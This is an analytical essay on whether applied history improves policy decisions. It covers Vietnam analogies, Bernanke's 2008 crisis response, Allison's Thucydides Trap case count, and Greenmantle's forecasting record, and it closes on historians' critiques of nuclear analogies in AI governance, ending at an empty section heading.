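*Francis J. Gavin's Thinking Historically and the Building Blocks of Strategy* (The Strategy Leader's Craft, 2026) lists twelve questions that Gavin wants officials to work through. The first, "How did we get here?", calls for a timeline. Officials who start it with the Bolshevik Revolution in 1917 would rank causes differently from those who start it with the rise of China in 1979. A student of the Vietnam War who asks the second, "What else is happening?", would be reminded that the administration escalating the war was also working with the Soviet Union to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other questions cover what people are leaving unsaid, how foreigners see the matter, and whether the outcome was inevitable. Several of these are close to Neustadt and May's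 exercises.

Stieb argues that history has no lessons, but he gives a similar list of what officials can get from it. They can learn how the present came about, how other societies remember the same events, and how a decision looked to the people who had to make it. He says the best moments at the Naval War College come when a foreign student interrupts to say that his country doesn't see things that way. Stieb also wants students to feel how few good options some leaders had. Staying out of Vietnam was a harder choice for Johnson than it may seem now, because he had inherited a failing ally and a consensus in both parties against retreat, and he feared that a defeat would wreck his reforms at home.

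All this sounds wise, but it is hard to say what an official would do differently. Gavin's example is the invasion of Iraq. He thinks that if George W. Bush's administration had studied Vietnam first, it would have faced searching questions about propping up a foreign-backed regime, fighting a determined population and acting without broad international support. Those questions already contain the lessons of Vietnam, so Gavin is still offering lessons. An official who had drawn her questions from the 1991 Gulf War might have asked whether it was safe to leave Saddam in power again. Stieb mentions American officials who were reading about the reconstruction of Germany and Japan on a plane to Iraq in 2003. They were interested in history, but they needed to read about Iraq.

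Stieb also quotes the historian Gordon Wood, who thought history's only big lesson is that nothing works out quite as its managers intended. This lesson is a good reason to be humble, but it applies to waiting as much as to acting, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

Checklists at least make the habit teachable. At the 2026 meeting at the Hoover Institution, John Bew described the "Chilcot checklist", a laminated sheet that British ministers receive when they face a grave decision. The checklist, named after the inquiry into Britain's part in the Iraq War, draws its lessons from that one disaster. It lists questions that nobody asked at critical moments before the war. Bew thought the questions sensible but suspected that they bias ministers towards doing nothing, even when action might be better.

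People can also admire Gavin's questions without making a habit of asking them. The consultant who summarised the questions for The Strategy Leader's Craft had recently told a dinner of corporate strategists about Danaher, a small American conglomerate that adopted Toyota's production methods in the late 1980s and grew enormously. He wanted the strategists to be bolder about AI. He admitted afterwards that applying Gavin's questions rigorously would have meant asking how other companies had fared with the same methods.

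It is harder still to test whether the habit improves decisions. Past Speaks complained that historians who claim it does rely on anecdotes and on the testimony of successful people. Ferguson's consultancy marks its own predictions every year and aims to get between 66 and 75 per cent of them right. But Gavin says that historical thinking is not offered as a way to predict events, and Zelikow argued that a minister's record of predictions would mislead anyway, because the purpose of policy is to change the future. If an adviser's warning persuades the government to act and the disaster is averted, the warning looks like an error.

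A fairer test would examine the reasoning. Researchers could train one of two groups of officials in Gavin's questions, then give both groups the same papers from a past crisis, with the names and the outcome removed. Judges who did not know which group had been trained could count the presumptions each group noticed and the options it considered. This would show whether the training leads people to ask better questions. To learn whether better questions lead to better choices, researchers would have to follow many real decisions for years.

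### A historian in Downing Street

Bew had written biographies of Clement Attlee and of Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary who held together the coalition against Napoleon. In 2019, a colleague at King's College London asked him to work in government. He refused for two weeks before giving in, he told an interviewer for the Hoover Institution in 2024. He advised four prime ministers, starting with Boris Johnson.

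At the later Hoover Institution meeting, Bew compared academics who go into policy with the chemistry teacher in the television series *Breaking Bad*, who makes an unusually pure drug and assumes he only has to bring it to market, but soon finds that he has rivals and can't trust his partners. Bew said that people who apply history in government are "fundamentally compromising" what they do. They leave out the footnotes, talk to a tired minister on a plane, and have to start from the analogies the minister already believes. The first note Bew saw in 2019 warned the prime minister to avoid the "Thucydides Trap", Allison's name for the danger of war between a rising power and a ruling one. Bew thought the matter was more complicated, but whether he could explain why depended on the circumstances.

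An adviser can at least bring in people who know more. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Bew arranged a seminar of outside experts for Johnson, because intelligence reports could not show what would happen once the fighting began. Johnson already believed that Ukraine would fight, partly because of his reading of history and partly because he had travelled there, and Bew did not say that the seminar changed Johnson's mind. An adviser can also supply institutional memory. When Bew wanted to see the 1997 defence review, officials took about six weeks to find a copy in a basement.

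Bew thinks that ministers are now eager for history and that too few historians are willing to provide it. The ancient historian Neville Morley (2016), in *Do We Really Want Historians as Policy Advisers?*, doubted that ministers and historians want the same thing. He described a 1990 meeting at which Norman Stone, Fritz Stern, Timothy Garton Ash and others were to advise Margaret Thatcher on German reunification. They tried to set out the main events of modern German history, but she and her officials kept demanding definite statements about "the German character" and whether the Germans could be trusted. Bew and Morley may both be right, since a minister can want more history and still want simple answers from it.

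It is also hard to find out what an adviser contributed. The ANU National Security College calls Bew the author of Britain's last two national security strategies. In the Hoover Institution interview, Bew said he never quite calls himself the "pen holder", because ministers and departments agree such documents between them, and joked that this lets him disown anything he disagrees with. Other historians can't check a remark he made to a prime minister on a plane the way they can check a book against its sources.

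Party loyalty seems to have been less of a problem. Church and Rodgers's *The John Bew profile* quotes someone who was unsure that Bew is a Conservative at all, and Bew later served a Labour government, by then as a civil servant. But an adviser with no ties to a party can still lack independence from the government.

### Independence and choice of subject

Allison and Ferguson's council of historians would face the same pressures with more publicity. Allison and Ferguson distinguish the careful analogies of trained historians from amateur ones. Morley saw no essential difference except the speaker's status, because anyone who wants an analogy to persuade has to stress the likenesses and explain away the differences. He goes too far, since a trained historian is more likely to know what she has left out, but a president who hears only her conclusion can't tell what that is.

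A critic in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, excerpted in History News Network's *Criticism for the proposal by Graham Allison and Niall Ferguson*, thought the council a sensible idea but asked whether the need for it was the state's or the historians'. Enrolments in history were falling, and a new public role might save the profession. Ten years later Allison asked whether shrinking history departments had created an opening for applied historians. Historians who also want to save their profession can still give good advice, but they have a reason to promise more than they can deliver.

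A worse danger than overselling is that a government can use history constantly but mainly to justify itself. Cohen and Mandler cite Walt Rostow, an economic historian who told the history of the world as a series of stages leading to modern prosperity. In their view, he used this history to make propaganda for the powerful. He became Lyndon Johnson's national security adviser and firmly supported the Vietnam War. Rana Mitter, a historian of China, told the Hoover Institution meeting that the Chinese Communist Party was one of the best examples of applied history in use. In 2021 the party set out its ideas in a long resolution about its own past, which dwelt on a 1942 campaign to correct members who had strayed from the official line.

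Historians have kept more independence when governments asked them to investigate something specific and then let them publish. The Dutch report on Srebrenica is the clearest case. In Britain, the historian Gill Bennett examined the Zinoviev letter, which damaged the Labour Party before the 1924 election. Andrew Southam recounts in Civil Service World that she found the letter was probably a forgery but that there had been no establishment conspiracy against Labour, so her findings may not have fully satisfied either side. *History and Foreign Policy* (2016), an essay by Hal Brands and Jeremi Suri for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, recommends that governments commission internal histories of their own successes and failures. President Kennedy asked Neustadt for one after the cancellation of the Skybolt missile caused a crisis with Britain. Such a history is direct in Zelikow's sense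 and arrives while the officials involved can still use it, but outsiders may have to wait decades to judge whether it was honest.

Armitage and Guldi ended their reply to Cohen and Mandler by quoting Mandler against himself. He had once written that historians have no higher responsibility than "to remember the long term". But in the full passage, which they put in a footnote, Mandler was warning historians about politicians, lobbyists and journalists who want to borrow their authority for a campaign. The long-term interest he had in mind was the integrity of the historian's craft.

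Even an honest adviser can draw only on the history that somebody has written. Gavin complains that university departments have given up war, peace and diplomacy as unworthy of study, and have left more confident disciplines to advise officials. The wider field of political history may be healthier. Zelizer, in History News Network's *Julian Zelizer says political history is doing ok*, told two other pessimists that its long period on the margins was over. Others have the opposite worry, that applied history is written entirely from the viewpoint of those at the top. Bew's books are about a foreign secretary, a prime minister and the idea of *Realpolitik*, and King's College London (2022) praises his biographies for reconstructing the decisions that politicians faced. Officials who read them learn how the world looked to people in positions like their own.

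An official may need to know how a past policy looked to the people it affected. Brands and Suri think one of the worst mistakes before the invasion of Iraq was paying too little attention to what decades of dictatorship and sectarian division would mean for a quick transition to democracy. Biographies of American presidents would not have helped with that. Historians can also influence governments without writing about them. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down the remaining American laws against sodomy after receiving a brief from historians of sexuality that Cohen and Mandler call pivotal.

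Governments are also bad at predicting which subjects they will need. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, students at King's wanted to study terrorism and intelligence, and much of the available expertise went into counter-insurgency. Bew recalled that his department kept its specialists on Russia, the Caucasus and nuclear deterrence, although they were out of fashion and officials seldom asked for their advice. A council that worked only on the president's questions would have had little reason to employ such specialists before 2022.

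## Has applied history led to better decisions?

Officials constantly use the past, with or without a historian's help. Brands and Suri, in their essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describe a chain of analogies in American policy. Memories of the First World War influenced the response to the Balkan wars of the 1990s, which in turn influenced the decision to intervene in Libya in 2011, and Libya then influenced President Obama's approach to Syria. Applied historians want officials to use history more carefully. To show that their work improves decisions, they need evidence that history changed a decision and that the new decision was better than the one that would otherwise have been made. Researchers have studied whether history influences decisions much more than whether it improves them.

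### What the analogies did in 1965

In the best-known study, *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) asked whether analogies shaped the American decision to fight in Vietnam or only helped to justify it to the public. He interviewed senior officials and read recently declassified documents. Private records matter because someone who uses an analogy only to persuade the public has less reason to use it in private. For example, while President Johnson was deciding whether to send large forces, he wrote himself a note: "To give in = another Munich." Khong (2021), in *Beware of Munich*, adds that Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly told him that Vietnam was not another Munich.

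Advisers also use analogies to persuade each other, so finding them in private papers does not prove that they shaped decisions. Khong therefore asked whether the analogies could explain why Johnson chose one option and rejected the others. In Khong's account, officials use an analogy to judge what kind of problem they face, how much is at stake, what to do, how likely it is to work and whether it is right. Munich explains why Johnson thought he had to fight but not why he limited the war, whereas Korea explains both. American troops had saved South Korea, but when they advanced into the North, China entered the war. Officials who had Korea in mind would want to send troops but avoid anything that might provoke China. George Ball, the under-secretary of state, used a third analogy, the French defeat by Vietnamese communists at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, to argue for getting out, but he lost the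 argument. Khong concluded that these three analogies can account for the choices of 1965.

This test is demanding because an analogy has to predict more than the decision to intervene. But other explanations predict the same middle course. Johnson's fear for his domestic reforms gave him reason to avoid both defeat and all-out war, and China's border with North Vietnam was a reason for caution even without the memory of Korea. Khong showed that officials used the analogies in their private debates and that the analogies fitted the decision, but it is less certain that Johnson would have chosen differently without them.

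Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, asked the same question about the Gulf crisis of 1991 and reached the opposite conclusion. They concluded that members of Congress used the Munich and Vietnam analogies mostly as "post-hoc justifications" for choices that ideology and party had already determined (quoted in David and Prémont's paper on Iraq). Both findings could be right, because members of Congress were explaining public votes, while Johnson's advisers were arguing in private about which of several options to take. Mumford, a political scientist at Nottingham, thinks that since the start of the War on Terror, officials have more often chosen analogies to justify policies they hold for ideological reasons. If so, Khong's findings may be a poor guide to recent decisions.

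Leaders have a motive to cite the past in public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's response to an invented foreign policy problem. When the president justified the policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. Analogies worked better than appeals to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned justifications such as expert advice. A president can gain from citing an analogy that had no effect on his own thinking, so speeches are poor evidence of what influenced him.

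If Khong is right about 1965, history did change a decision, probably for the worse. Khong wrote in 2021 that specialists had found that analogies generally mislead policymakers. Blair and colleagues cite Ernest May's complaint about untested comparisons, as well as later studies which found that people give too much weight to recent events and to failures.

But scholars who study analogies mostly choose wars and crises, often ones that ended badly. An analogy that kept a government out of trouble leaves them little to study, so nobody knows how often analogies mislead. Inboden agrees that policymakers often misuse history but argues that they use it in more varied ways than their critics realise. Applied historians can also answer that Johnson's advisers were amateurs and that their own method is meant to prevent such mistakes. That is a fair answer, but to support it they need a case in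 which someone who knew the history well used it and made a better decision.

### The Federal Reserve in 2008

The movement's favourite example is Ben Bernanke, the scholar of the Great Depression who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2006. In September 2008 share prices plunged, credit between the big banks froze, and the shock spread abroad almost at once. Bernanke wrote in his 2015 memoir that understanding these events in the context of history "proved invaluable", and the Belfer Center's manifesto quotes the passage. He thought the crisis was best understood as a descendant of the financial panics of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Some critics called his interest in the Depression an obsession.

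This knowledge could plausibly have helped. An official who sees an ordinary recession cuts interest rates and waits, whereas one who sees a panic lends quickly to institutions that are losing their funding, because he knows that bank failures made the slump of the 1930s much worse. Bernanke's Federal Reserve lent to such institutions and later bought mortgage-backed securities.

The evidence that history made the difference is mainly Bernanke's own account, which he published seven years later. Better evidence might exist in the transcripts of the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, which are released after about five years. A researcher could search them for arguments based on the 1930s that came before a decision and changed somebody's mind. She would also have to separate the influence of history from that of economics. Bernanke had developed a theory of how bank failures deepen a slump,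 and a colleague who knew the theory but had never read about 1931 might have recommended the same loans.

Other central banks offer a rough comparison. The Bank of Japan had bought bonds on a large scale from 2001, so the Federal Reserve's purchases were less novel than the manifesto implies. The Bank of England started buying government bonds in March 2009, under a governor who was not known as a scholar of the Depression. This suggests officials could reach similar policies without Bernanke's training, unless the British were copying him. A researcher would learn more by studying the weeks before anyone could copy the Americans. If, among equally able central bankers facing similar banking trouble, those who knew the 1930s well acted sooner, that would be real evidence for applied history.

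Bernanke's knowledge did not help him foresee the crisis. In March 2007 he told Congress that the subprime mortgage trouble seemed likely to be contained. A defender could reasonably say that history is more useful for recognising a panic than for predicting one. But Allison and Ferguson chose the case after it had turned out fairly well, and they call it "sheer good luck" that a student of economic history held the job. Even if they are right about Bernanke, he was an expert making his own decisions, whereas a council of historians would be advising a president who might not listen.

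### Sixteen rivalries

Allison's study of the Thucydides Trap examined 16 rivalries between a rising power and a ruling one and counted 12 wars, the figure the manifesto cites. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that Allison and his team at Harvard began by noting the rivalries described in general histories, and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle serious disagreements. They counted a conflict as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people a year.

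The name "Thucydides Trap" comes from Thucydides' remark that the growth of Athenian power, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made war inevitable. Specialists on ancient Greece had disputed this long before Allison used it. In his review *There is no Thucydides Trap* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2017), the historian Arthur Waldron complains that Allison's index omits two great classicists, Donald Kagan and Ernst Badian, who had rejected the explanation. Freedman's review of Allison's book, also titled *Destined for War* (2017), points out that Athens had not been gaining much power before the war. Athens may instead have mismanaged its alliances, and Thucydides may have blamed larger forces to protect the reputation of Pericles, the Athenian leader he admired. Oxford Analytica's *IR theorists misrepresent Thucydides* adds that Thucydides was narrating a war, not writing a handbook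 for statesmen.

These objections undermine the name "Thucydides's Trap" more than the count of wars. The 16 cases don't include Athens and Sparta, so the count could be right even if Thucydides was wrong about the Peloponnesian War.

Allison's count also depends on which cases he includes. MacDougall (2017), in another review titled *Destined for War*, found that between 2012 and 2014 Allison reported 11 wars in 15 cases, and from 2015 he reported 12 in 16. He then replaced one peaceful case with another. The project's website also listed 14 further candidates, of which seven had led to war and seven had not. If Allison added them all, the total would be 19 wars in 30 cases, or 63 per cent. He might have good reasons to leave them out, since the second phase of the project includes regional rivalries and lesser powers.

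RSIS (2019), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, asks why the list includes Sweden's seventeenth-century challenge to the Habsburgs but not Prussia's later challenge to Austria. Prussia and Austria fought in 1866, so including them would raise the rate of war slightly, to 13 in 17. The criteria therefore look loose, but there is no sign that Allison chose the cases to make war seem more likely.

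Historians also dispute what some of the wars were about. Allison counts the First World War as a case of Britain facing a rising Germany. Freedman replies that the naval race between them was over before July 1914, and that the war grew out of a quarrel between Austria and Serbia which their allies, Germany and Russia, mismanaged. If any country feared a rising power, it may have been Germany, fearing Russia. MacDougall objects that Bismarck used the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 to unite the German states around Prussia, so it is odd to describe that war as a trap he fell into.

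Suppose a second researcher accepts both objections, thinks a third war had little to do with a rising power, and recodes all three as cases in which the trap did not lead to war.

| Treatment of the three disputed wars | Wars | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them, as Allison does | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| Recode them as "no war" | 9 | 16 | 56% |
| Leave them out altogether | 9 | 13 | 69% |

Each recoded war lowers the rate by about six percentage points, because there are only 16 cases. The second row is harsh, since three wars did take place, but the third may be fairer. The two researchers could agree on every battle and document and still give a president figures almost 20 points apart.

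Even 56 per cent would be alarming, so Allison's warning could still hold after this recoding. The lack of a comparison group is harder to defend. All 16 cases involve a rising power, so the study can't show whether rivals fought more often when one of them was rising. The great powers of early modern Europe went to war frequently, for many reasons. If rivals with a stable balance of power also fought in about three-quarters of comparable periods, the rise of a new power made no difference.

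The age of the cases matters too. In the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, the two most recent cases are the Cold War and the growth of German influence in Europe since the 1990s, both peaceful. Allison's rate is 12 wars in 14 cases before 1945 and none in two since. Freedman thinks that nuclear weapons help explain the peaceful end of the Cold War, and that we can learn little about China from fifteenth-century Portugal and Spain. Hanania adds in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that China has overtaken Japan and Russia in economic output without a war. Two or three peaceful cases can't prove that the danger has passed, but they resemble the present more than the other 14 do.

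Allison has answered some of these criticisms. The Belfer Center says that the usual worries about selection bias do not arise because he sought "the entire universe of cases" and not a sample. That answer depends on a clear way to tell which cases belong in the universe. But New York University researchers who tried to replicate the study found no formal definition of a "rising" or "ruling" power, and the Belfer Center acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power. Even a complete set of past cases would not show that the next case will resemble them.

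In an appendix that Hanania quotes, Allison agrees that 16 cases are too few to support laws or regularities. He says he wanted to explore a phenomenon, not to build "a data set for statisticians". Hanania objects that Allison had also written in The Atlantic that, judging by the historical record, war is "more likely than not". The objection is fair, because the count of cases is the only basis for that statement.

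Allison also says, in Belfer Center's *Destined for War*, that his aim is "not to predict the future but to prevent it", which makes it almost impossible to tell whether his warning was right. Freedman recalls that in 2004 Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within a decade to be more likely than not "on the current path". No attack came. Allison may have been wrong, or governments may have prevented one by guarding their nuclear material better. A warning can also make things worse. *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan, who fears that leaders who are told that such shifts of power are dangerous may bring on the conflict they expect.

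Allison did reach his intended audience. According to Freedman, Obama and Xi Jinping discussed the trap at a summit and vowed to avoid it. Allison also briefed National Security Council staff in April 2017. But it is unclear what any of them should have done differently. MacDougall compares two of the peaceful cases. Britain avoided war with the United States by giving way in one dispute after another, while the United States avoided war with the Soviet Union by opposing it everywhere with every means short of direct attack. He suggests comparing each case with the present by Neustadt and May's method, and an official who did that would have little need for the 75 per cent figure.

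### Greenmantle's record

Ferguson thinks the market provides a better test than the university, because people who make bad forecasts there lose money. He founded an advisory firm, Greenmantle, in 2011, and described its record at the Hoover Institution's anniversary meeting in 2026. The firm attaches probabilities to its forecasts and marks them every year, aiming to get 66 to 75 per cent right. He joked that a firm that gets only half right should close, because its clients could toss a coin instead.

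Ferguson listed some impressive successes by Greenmantle. He said the firm told clients in January 2020 that the biggest pandemic since 1918 had almost certainly begun, warned of inflation in February 2021, and in December 2021 predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its analysts compared Ukraine to Finland in 1939 and South Korea in 1950, so they expected a longer war than people who thought Ukraine would collapse in a week. The firm also predicted Donald Trump's victory in 2024, and by 20 February 2026 it put the chance of joint American and Israeli strikes on Iran at 84 per cent.

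Ferguson also acknowledged mistakes. Greenmantle expected a recession in 2023 that did not happen, and in 2026 it did not expect the Strait of Hormuz to stay closed for so long. He misjudged the 2016 Brexit referendum too, and blamed the error on having grown too close to David Cameron and George Osborne, who were leading the campaign to remain.

The miss on the recession matters because the firm had used what Ferguson called its characteristic method. Its analysts searched every past recession for common variables, then relied too heavily on one, the growth of credit after inflation. Some of the successes are harder to credit to history. Ferguson checked the inflation forecast with Larry Summers, an economist who had reached the same conclusion, and he said the firm spends much of its time finding out what decision-makers are thinking. Judging whether applied history works requires knowing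 whether the good forecasts came from history or from well-placed contacts.

Ferguson gave the hit rate the firm was aiming for, not the rate it had achieved. Greenmantle's reports are not public, so outsiders can't count the forecasts or check their wording, which can decide whether a forecast was right. In 2023 the firm repeatedly warned that something would derail the agreement then taking shape between Israel and Saudi Arabia, but could not say whether Hamas or Hezbollah would be responsible. Ferguson counts this as a warning of an event like the Hamas attack of 7 October. The warning was useful, but many other events would also have fulfilled it.

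Even a published hit rate would not measure skill without a baseline, the score someone could get without special knowledge. Suppose a client asks 100 questions of the form "Will this country have a war, coup or default this year?", and the answer turns out to be yes for 20 of them. The table compares an imaginary firm with two forecasters who know nothing about the countries.

| Forecaster | Warnings given | Disasters caught | False alarms | Correct answers |
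|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Warns about 40 countries at random | 40 | 8 | 32 | 56 |
| The firm | 40 | 15 | 25 | 70 |

The firm gets 70 per cent right, which is within Greenmantle's target, but it is right less often than someone who always says no. It still has some skill, because it catches 15 disasters, whereas random warnings would catch about eight. A client who can protect himself cheaply would much prefer the firm to someone who always says no. The coin in Ferguson's joke is the right baseline only when both answers are equally likely. On questions with four equally likely answers, guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so 66 per cent would be excellent.

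### How to score historical advice

Since Greenmantle states probabilities, it could use a better measure, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The forecast of 84 per cent for strikes on Iran scores about 0.03, because the strikes took place, and would have scored about 0.71 if they had not. In the example of the 100 countries, someone who knew only that about a fifth of them would have a disaster, and said 20 per cent every time, would score 0.16. A firm that knew more should be able to score lower.

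To test what history contributes, researchers could give two teams the same questions and the same current information, and add historians to only one of them. An outsider would have to choose the questions beforehand, so that neither team could pick easy ones or count only its successes. If the team with historians scored clearly better over several hundred questions, that would be stronger evidence that history helps than any memoir can provide. Several historians from outside Allison's team could also check his study by independently applying written definitions of "rising" and "ruling" to the same list of rivalries and publishing how often they disagreed. They would still know how 1914 ended, but readers would at least see how much of the 75 per cent depended on one team's judgement.

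Policy advice is harder to score than a market forecast, as Ferguson acknowledged, because a minister who acts never sees what would have happened if she had done nothing. Advisers can partly get around this by making a separate forecast for each option. Only the forecast for the chosen option can be checked, but over many decisions those forecasts would add up to a record. In 1965, for instance, an adviser who cited the Korean War could have written down how likely China was to send combat troops if the Americans bombed North Vietnam, and how soon Hanoi would offer to negotiate. Johnson could have begun checking those forecasts within a year.

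## Where do historians correct AI researchers' nuclear comparisons?

AI governance researchers' favourite source of precedents is the history of nuclear weapons. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on this history. She searched the web and databases of articles and preprints for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" alongside "artificial intelligence". She kept works in English that were mainly about the risks or governance of AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear past. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without looking closely at any nuclear case or theory, recommended nothing, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

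She sorted the works by the problem they address.

| Problem | Nuclear history used | An idea for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The discovery of fission in 1938 and the first attempts at control | Start safety work early, because secrets leak |
| International security | Deterrence, arms races, non-proliferation | Restrict advanced chips as governments restrict bomb material |
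| International institutions and agreements | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), arms control treaties | An "IAEA for AI" |
| Safety rules within a country | Regulation of nuclear power, liability law | Make developers show that risks stay below a set threshold |

Critics usually object that AI is too different from nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are one narrow class of weapon. Companies do most of the work on AI, and software is easy to copy and hard to detect. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts people from practical rules for particular sectors. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close likeness. It can show people what to avoid, give them useful concepts, or make bold proposals easier to discuss.

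Her reply addresses critics who think AI is unlike nuclear technology. Historians complain instead that AI researchers often get the nuclear side of the comparison wrong.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the agency to the US Senate as a precedent for regulating technology. An article on AI published by CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, says nuclear governance has been widely effective for decades. Elisabeth Röhrlich, who teaches at the University of Vienna and has written a history of the IAEA, thinks such comparisons oversimplify the history, as she writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*.

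One belief she disputes is that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Klyman and Piliero draw this contrast in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which use the fuel they receive in light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. They argue that no comparable "mode" separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

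Röhrlich answers that the line between peaceful and military uses did not come with nuclear technology either. States negotiated it, and most proliferation crises were about where it lay. They adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not the most foolproof ones. India's first nuclear test is an example. According to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*, two IAEA inspectors were in the country at the time, and one of them learned of the test from the newspapers. India had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, but Canada did not accept that a nuclear explosion could be peaceful.

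Klyman and Piliero's own example supports Röhrlich, because the partner countries have to agree not to enrich uranium. But uranium still differs from AI. Although the same machines can enrich it for a power station or a bomb, inspectors can measure how enriched it is, and nobody can copy a tonne of it like a file. Once negotiators had decided where to draw the line, they had something physical to measure. Chips are also physical and can be counted, which is one reason many of the works Hatz reviewed concentrate on them.

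The idea of a clear line between the civilian and military atom also suited the IAEA. Melina Buns explains in a discussion of Röhrlich's book (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues 2024, *Roundtable Review 15-24*) that the agency could defend its double task only by keeping the two strictly apart and presenting itself as purely technical. Maria Rentetzi calls the distinction a "myth". AI researchers who treat the line as a fact of physics may therefore be repeating the agency's account of itself. Rentetzi's own evidence is less convincing. She cites Russia's seizure of the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia power stations in 2022, which shows that armies fight over civilian plants but not that such plants help anyone build a bomb.

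Several of the works Hatz reviewed also say that AI lacks the consensus about risk that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures of the time believed they could not stop the spread, and it took more than a decade to set up the first international nuclear authority.

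The Soviet response supports her. David Holloway, a Stanford historian who wrote the standard account of Stalin's bomb, described it in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small research project into a crash programme, which by 1951 involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium. Before talks at the United Nations opened in June 1946, Moscow and Washington had discussed the bomb only to arrange those talks. Moscow immediately concluded from Hiroshima that it needed a bomb as fast as possible. An AI disaster might push governments to unite, but it might also show some of them what the technology can do.

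Röhrlich's remaining correction concerns motives. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech as a way to share civilian technology and prevent the spread of weapons. She argues that he also wanted to make nuclear development respectable despite its risks, draw public attention away from weapons and shape the new world order. Buns notes that other countries joined mainly for technical assistance, that the agency became central to non-proliferation only after the 1968 treaty, and that people came to know it as the "nuclear watchdog" only around the turn of the century.

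Someone who cites the IAEA as a model for an AI watchdog is therefore copying the agency of recent decades and leaving out the bargain that persuaded countries to join. This is the Whig habit of reading an institution's present purpose back into its beginnings. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the works Hatz reviewed, is an exception. It copies the bargain by offering countries that join a share in the benefits of AI and restricting chips for those that stay out.

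Röhrlich's history has gaps that matter for AI. Buns finds the nuclear industry missing from it, and Toshihiro Higuchi would have liked more on civil society and other international organisations. Röhrlich replied that she had deliberately concentrated on certain actors. Companies build most AI, so AI researchers may want to know how private firms influenced the early nuclear rules, and they will need other sources for that.

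### The Manhattan Project

People who want governments to put more money into AI often use the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, as a model. A US government commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AI in 2024. Five years earlier, the historian Martin and the philosopher of science Halina had explained in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* why they distrusted such proposals.

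By 1942, they write, the Manhattan Project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, whereas nobody yet understands the principles behind intelligence. The project had a clear goal, and everyone involved knew after the first test that they had reached it, but AI researchers cannot agree on what would count as general intelligence. Fascism had driven many of Europe's best physicists to the United States, where the government could gather them behind a fence in wartime, while AI experts work for companies with different aims. Fear of a Nazi bomb also motivated the project, which cost $2 billion, or about $30 billion in 2019 dollars.

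Their best correction is to the belief that the Manhattan Project was a triumph of physics. Most of the effort went into engineering: separating the right kind of uranium, manufacturing plutonium and making it explode. The government kept that work secret, while physicists published their basic research before and after the war, so people who relied on the public record gave the physics too much credit. Martin and Halina give it slightly too little. Enrico Fermi's team did not achieve the first chain reaction until December 1942, and in 1944 Los Alamos discovered that its plutonium split spontaneously too often for the planned bomb and had to design a different one.

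Martin and Halina's account of AI is more dated than their account of the bomb. They thought a crash AI programme would be a risky investment while the underlying principles were unknown. Companies have since spent far more than $30 billion on AI, and their systems have improved enormously, though there is still no theory of intelligence. Martin and Halina also wrote that worries about AI did not approach the wartime fear of Hitler. In 2023 hundreds of experts signed a statement that put the risk from AI on a level with nuclear war.

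The $30 billion figure for the Manhattan Project's cost was misleading even in 2019, because it adjusts for inflation but not for economic growth. In 1944 the project took 0.4 per cent of American output. The same share today would be more than $100 billion in a single year.

Martin and Halina do accept one similarity, which is that the Manhattan Project succeeded in making a weapon but not in controlling what happened next. In the Franck Report of 1945, physicists in Chicago warned that using the bomb would lead to an arms race and a loss of American moral authority, and the government used it anyway. Martin and Halina expect the people who build AI to have as little say. This comparison has held up better than their five contrasts because it does not depend on how AI works or what it costs.

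Some historians recommend comparing AI to the electrical grid instead of the bomb. Private companies built the grid piece by piece, amid quarrels over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. The grid is a good reminder that most technologies change the world without a single dramatic moment. But this analogy also misses some differences. For example, someone who had only the grid in mind might expect to have decades to write rules for AI.

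Hatz cites neither this essay nor Röhrlich's. This may be partly because her rules favour works that find lessons over works that mainly explain why a comparison fails.

### Szilard and the silent journals

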